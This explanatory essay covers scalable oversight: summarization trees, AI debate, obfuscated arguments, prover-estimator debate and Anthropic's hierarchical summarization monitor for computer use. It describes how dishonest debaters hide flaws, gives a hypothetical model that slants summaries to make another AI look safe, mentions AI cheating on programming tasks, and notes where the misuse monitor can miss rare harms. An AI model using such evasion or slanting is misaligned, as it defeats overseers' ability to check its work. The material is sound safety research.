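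The book project gives each side some support. Training on local judgments improved summaries of whole books, which is the kind of progress Christiano hoped for. But a theme made of small details is the kind of subproblem Wentworth had in mind, at least for a tree that splits a book by length. How much this matters depends on what the supervision is for. A modest average improvement is enough to keep training a summarizer, but a developer who wants to rule out a rare disaster needs something closer to a guarantee.

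Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection to Christiano's approach in 2018. In his example, many kind people each operate one part of an enormous mechanical computer by following written rules, and none knows what program it runs. Their kindness has no effect on what the program does. Yudkowsky concluded that well-meaning parts don't add up to a well-meaning whole without some further assumption, and asked what that assumption was.

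Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful process. The plan was to start with weak agents that weren't pursuing harmful goals and combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing such goals. Christiano thought the remaining disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be split, and hoped simple experiments would resolve it.

Summarization trees give an example of such a further assumption. The proof for accuracy depends on strict support and stable meanings, and there is no comparable proof for coverage. People who supervise AI work in parts therefore need to ask, for each quality they care about, whether judging the parts is enough to judge the whole, and under what conditions.

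### Letting an opponent choose which part to open

In a debate between AI systems, one system answers a question and supports its answer with several simpler claims. Its opponent picks one of these claims to dispute. The first system then supports that claim with simpler ones, and so on until a human judge can check the disputed claim directly. The judge follows a single path through the argument and never sees most of it.

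In an ideal version, both debaters play perfectly. Whether the judge can then always recognize the right answer depends on the factored cognition hypothesis:

*For every question, there is a tree of claims supporting the correct answer in which a judge can verify every leaf.*

Each claim in this tree must follow from the claims directly beneath it. If someone defends a wrong answer, at least one claim at every level along some path must be false or fail to follow, and a perfect opponent will lead the judge down that path. For iterated amplification to work, a good tree must exist, and the limited agents that split the question must also find it.

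A fixed summarization tree is a much weaker test of this idea, because a program cuts the book by length before anyone knows what matters, and nobody chooses which node to open. If such a tree fails, a better one may still exist. For example, the fixed tree loses the younger sister's resentment, but the passages that show it make an excellent argument tree.

An opponent could also help with coverage by pointing out an omission, which a judge can check more easily than a claim that nothing is missing. The judge would still have to decide whether the omitted material matters more than what the summary includes. That comparison might depend on much of the novel, and it is unclear how well debaters could break it into parts.

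### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters are not perfect. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) on experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them.

Debaters could make an ambiguous statement and choose its meaning later, once they knew which meaning would help. The new rules saved a copy of the debater at each statement, so that the opponent could ask that copy what it had meant. This is easy with AI debaters. Under the same rule in a summarization tree, a judge could ask a saved copy of the model that wrote "He asks for her hand" what the sentence meant, while that copy still had access to the passage.

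Dishonest debaters also made claims that were each correct but misleading together. An opponent who could dispute only one claim couldn't expose this. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better given all the claims in that round, and the opponent could dispute the answer to that question instead. This works when the misleading combination is within one round, but a theme scattered over 200 leaves wouldn't appear in a single round unless a debater gathered it there.

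Researchers studying debate found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. Such an argument contains a fatal flaw that neither debater can find, though both may know it exists.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that was published as a factoring challenge. Quick tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no factors picks some number X and makes two claims:

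- RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but would have to factor the number to say which. If the debate continues with one of the claims, the dishonest debater keeps splitting that claim's range in two. The judge will almost always end up with a small range that contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worried more about the physics questions they had been studying. As far as they could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for each one that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest argument.

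In their recipe, the debater starts with an answer that may be wrong and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, about half of these claims will be false, and anyone allowed to assume several relevant falsehoods can defend almost anything. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false, so questioning the debater won't reveal them.

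Honest arguments can look much the same. Two of the honest argument trees already had about 30 claims each before they were half written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is either small enough for a random search to find a flaw or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. A summarization tree of 220 nodes with a single bad one meets neither condition if that node decides whether the summary is true. A judge who checked ten nodes at random would find the bad one less than 5% of the time.

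### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, most recently revised in July 2026, describes a debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and the prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimate was.

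A dishonest prover might make an argument with ten subclaims, one of them false, when neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

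The paper proves two results about this game. An honest prover can always win if it knows the answer to every subclaim and the argument is stable. Against a dishonest prover, there is always an estimator that does well on average, using moderately more computation, even if the argument is unstable. Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability *e* of being wrong, then:

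*Probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × e*

The number ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the revision corrects this.

The second result holds only on average over many questions, so the debate can still reach the wrong answer on some of them. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for a step with *q* subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The game also rejects honest arguments that are unstable, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

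Later in 2026, Li and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, found a simpler game with a stronger guarantee. One debater splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent can either show that the argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate immediately, or pick a subclaim at random to examine further. More important subclaims are more likely to be picked.

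In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it. If a debater lists two thirds of the papers as supporting a false claim, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly listed, which is a quarter of the list. Checking one listed paper at random will therefore expose the lie at least a quarter of the time, which corresponds to ρ = 4. But if the debater lists only 50 of 99 papers, a single mistake could reverse the majority. The opponent would have to check all 50, so the rules reject the argument.

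Over *d* levels of splitting, one run of the game catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this probability is 1 in 64, so about 290 runs would catch a false answer 99% of the time. Each run ends with one human judgment, whereas checking the whole tree would take about 970,000 judgments if every claim had 99 subclaims.

This guarantee holds for each individual question, unlike the earlier one, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method of this general kind can do substantially better if asking people is the only way to learn what they would judge.

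Applied to novels, their analysis implies that a false claim about a theme can, surprisingly, be easier to catch than one false claim in a summary. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims and one is false. A single random check finds it only 1 time in 20, and ruling out such an error requires checking all 20. Now suppose a debater says that resentment is a theme of the sisters' novel and lists 120 of its 200 passages as evidence. Everyone agrees that the claim is true if at least 60 passages show resentment. If the claim is false, at least 61 of the listed passages don't show it, so one random check exposes the false claim more than half the time. Five checks, which take about 12 minutes of reading, expose it about 97% of the time.

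A fixed tree can lose a theme entirely, but in a debate a theme is among the easiest things to verify by sampling, because the debater has already named it and said where to look.

### Why proofs compose

A mathematical proof is as sensitive as an argument can be, since one invalid step can ruin it. By the standard of stability, a proof with thousands of steps would be untrustworthy. But mathematicians can trust such a proof if they write it in a formal language such as Lean and have a program check every step. If each step is valid, the theorem follows, even if nobody understands the whole proof.

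Checking a formal proof step by step relies on the same induction as checking a summarization tree for strict accuracy node by node, but a formal proof meets the conditions far better. Its terms keep their definitions throughout, and the program that checks it rejects a step that is merely plausible. The program also makes far fewer mistakes than people who judge English sentences, so it doesn't wrongly reject long proofs the way they wrongly reject large trees.

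*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests dividing the work along these lines. Debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate less precise ones, such as whether the evidence shows that a drug works. These methods would cover every important question if each were either formal enough to prove or supported by enough evidence that a few mistakes wouldn't change the answer. The paper presents this condition only as an optimistic hope.

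Novels raise many questions whose answers are highly sensitive to small details but can't be checked formally. In the invented mystery, the alibi fails because of one remark about a clock. The remark is in ordinary English, and no proof checker can determine what the gardener meant or whether the murderer knew about the clock.

Formal proof has a similar coverage problem. The program confirms that the theorem follows from the definitions, but someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it answers the original question.

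### What separate rewards encourage

Judging in parts also affects what a model learns. Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary separately, so training had no tendency to remove a distortion that no node's judge could see. If the distortion also made individual summaries slightly more appealing, training would have strengthened it. For example, if judges mildly preferred summaries in which characters have clear motives, a model trained on their verdicts could make every character in a subtle novel seem simpler, although no judge would have asked for that.

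Rewarding the final summary would penalize a distortion spread over many nodes if the judge had read the book. It would also give the model a reason to shape the lower summaries so that the final one looked good, which is risky when the judge hasn't read the book. Rewarding each node separately doesn't penalize such a distortion, but it also doesn't reward the model for coordinating one, because the model earns nothing extra for a leaf summary that hides an awkward fact when the root summary scores well.

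A model could still have picked up a tendency to mislead from other parts of its training. Suppose it summarizes 200 reports on another AI system's behavior and tends to make that system look safe. A minor sign of trouble appears in 120 of the reports, and the model omits it every time. Each leaf judge passes its summary because several other details in the report mattered more.

An honest model with the same instructions and length limit could write exactly the same summaries, just as it would leave out the sisters' resentment. Judges can't tell the two models apart by evaluating any single node. The final summary is equally misleading in both cases, but the difference between the models matters when people try to fix the problem. If they tell the judges to look for minor signs of trouble, the honest model's summaries should improve, but the other model might keep those signs and leave out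 something else.

Comparing omissions from many nodes would give better evidence. A reviewer could collect 40 details of similar importance that the model left out and count how many reflect badly on the system. If favorable and unfavorable details were equally common in the reports and equally likely to be dropped, 30 or more of the 40 would be unfavorable only about 0.1% of the time. That result would show that the summaries were slanted, but not why. For example, nothing suggests that deliberate deception by the models caused the party gap that Cunningham and colleagues found.

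The evidence for deliberate selection comes from other settings. People in Barnes and Christiano's experiments chose true claims that misled in combination, but they had been assigned to argue for false answers. Li and colleagues note that AI systems have cheated on programming tasks. The mistakes that Wu and colleagues reported, such as confused characters and missing themes, look like ordinary errors by a weak model. Neither their experiments nor those of Metropolitansky and Larson were designed to detect intentional distortion, so they don't show how a more capable model would behave.

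A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a related problem in a personal account of the center's work on understanding neural networks. A network of artificial neurons may be able to deceive people even though each neuron is too simple to do so, because deception can arise from how the parts interact. When a system is broken into pieces, each piece must therefore be harmless, and the pieces must also be unable to "conspire". The researcher suggests making the second condition precise by requiring each piece to be simple and independent of the others.

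The nodes of a summarization tree do simple jobs, but they are far from independent, because one model writes every summary and its output at one node becomes its input at another. Using different models for different nodes would help only to the extent that their errors differ, and Kohli's panel of judges suggests that different models often make the same mistakes.

### Summary trees that look for misuse

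Anthropic has used a small summarization tree to supervise AI. In October 2024 it released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on websites. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company looks for people who misuse this ability.

Programs that examine one interaction at a time can't detect some kinds of misuse. For example, a request that Claude click a button looks the same whether the user is testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks.

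The tree has two levels. At the lower level, a model condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. Each summary follows a set structure that covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result. At the upper level, a model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. In the report, the model rates how harmful the activity seems and cites typical interactions so that a person can look at the originals.

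Sumers and colleagues had people compare lower summaries with the original interactions. The raters judged 96% of these summaries accurate enough to determine whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough, allowing for minor flaws. The upper summaries were harder to evaluate because they contain broader inferences. Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice but gave no comparable figures.

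In this tree, the upper level can reveal something that no lower judge could see, whereas the trees for novels tended to lose such information. One reason is that Anthropic, like Cunningham and colleagues, decided in advance what each lower summary should report. The instructions also allowed for unexpected harms, and the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list of harms did not specifically include.

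A click farm is also a robust pattern in Li and colleagues' sense. If a user has 300 similar interactions and the error rates above apply, about 12 summaries will be too inaccurate and about 6 too incomplete, but the others will still show the pattern. If a user instead makes one attempt to buy explosives among 299 harmless interactions, detecting it depends on a single summary. At the measured rate, there would be a 1 in 50 chance that this summary was too incomplete, and the rate could be higher for rare and unusual requests.

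Anthropic's reviewers began with the upper summary. If they agreed that it indicated possible misuse, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions. This guards against false alarms and a misleading choice of citations. It does much less to find misuse missing from the upper summary, because a reviewer who saw nothing wrong in the summary had no reason to read the interactions beneath it.
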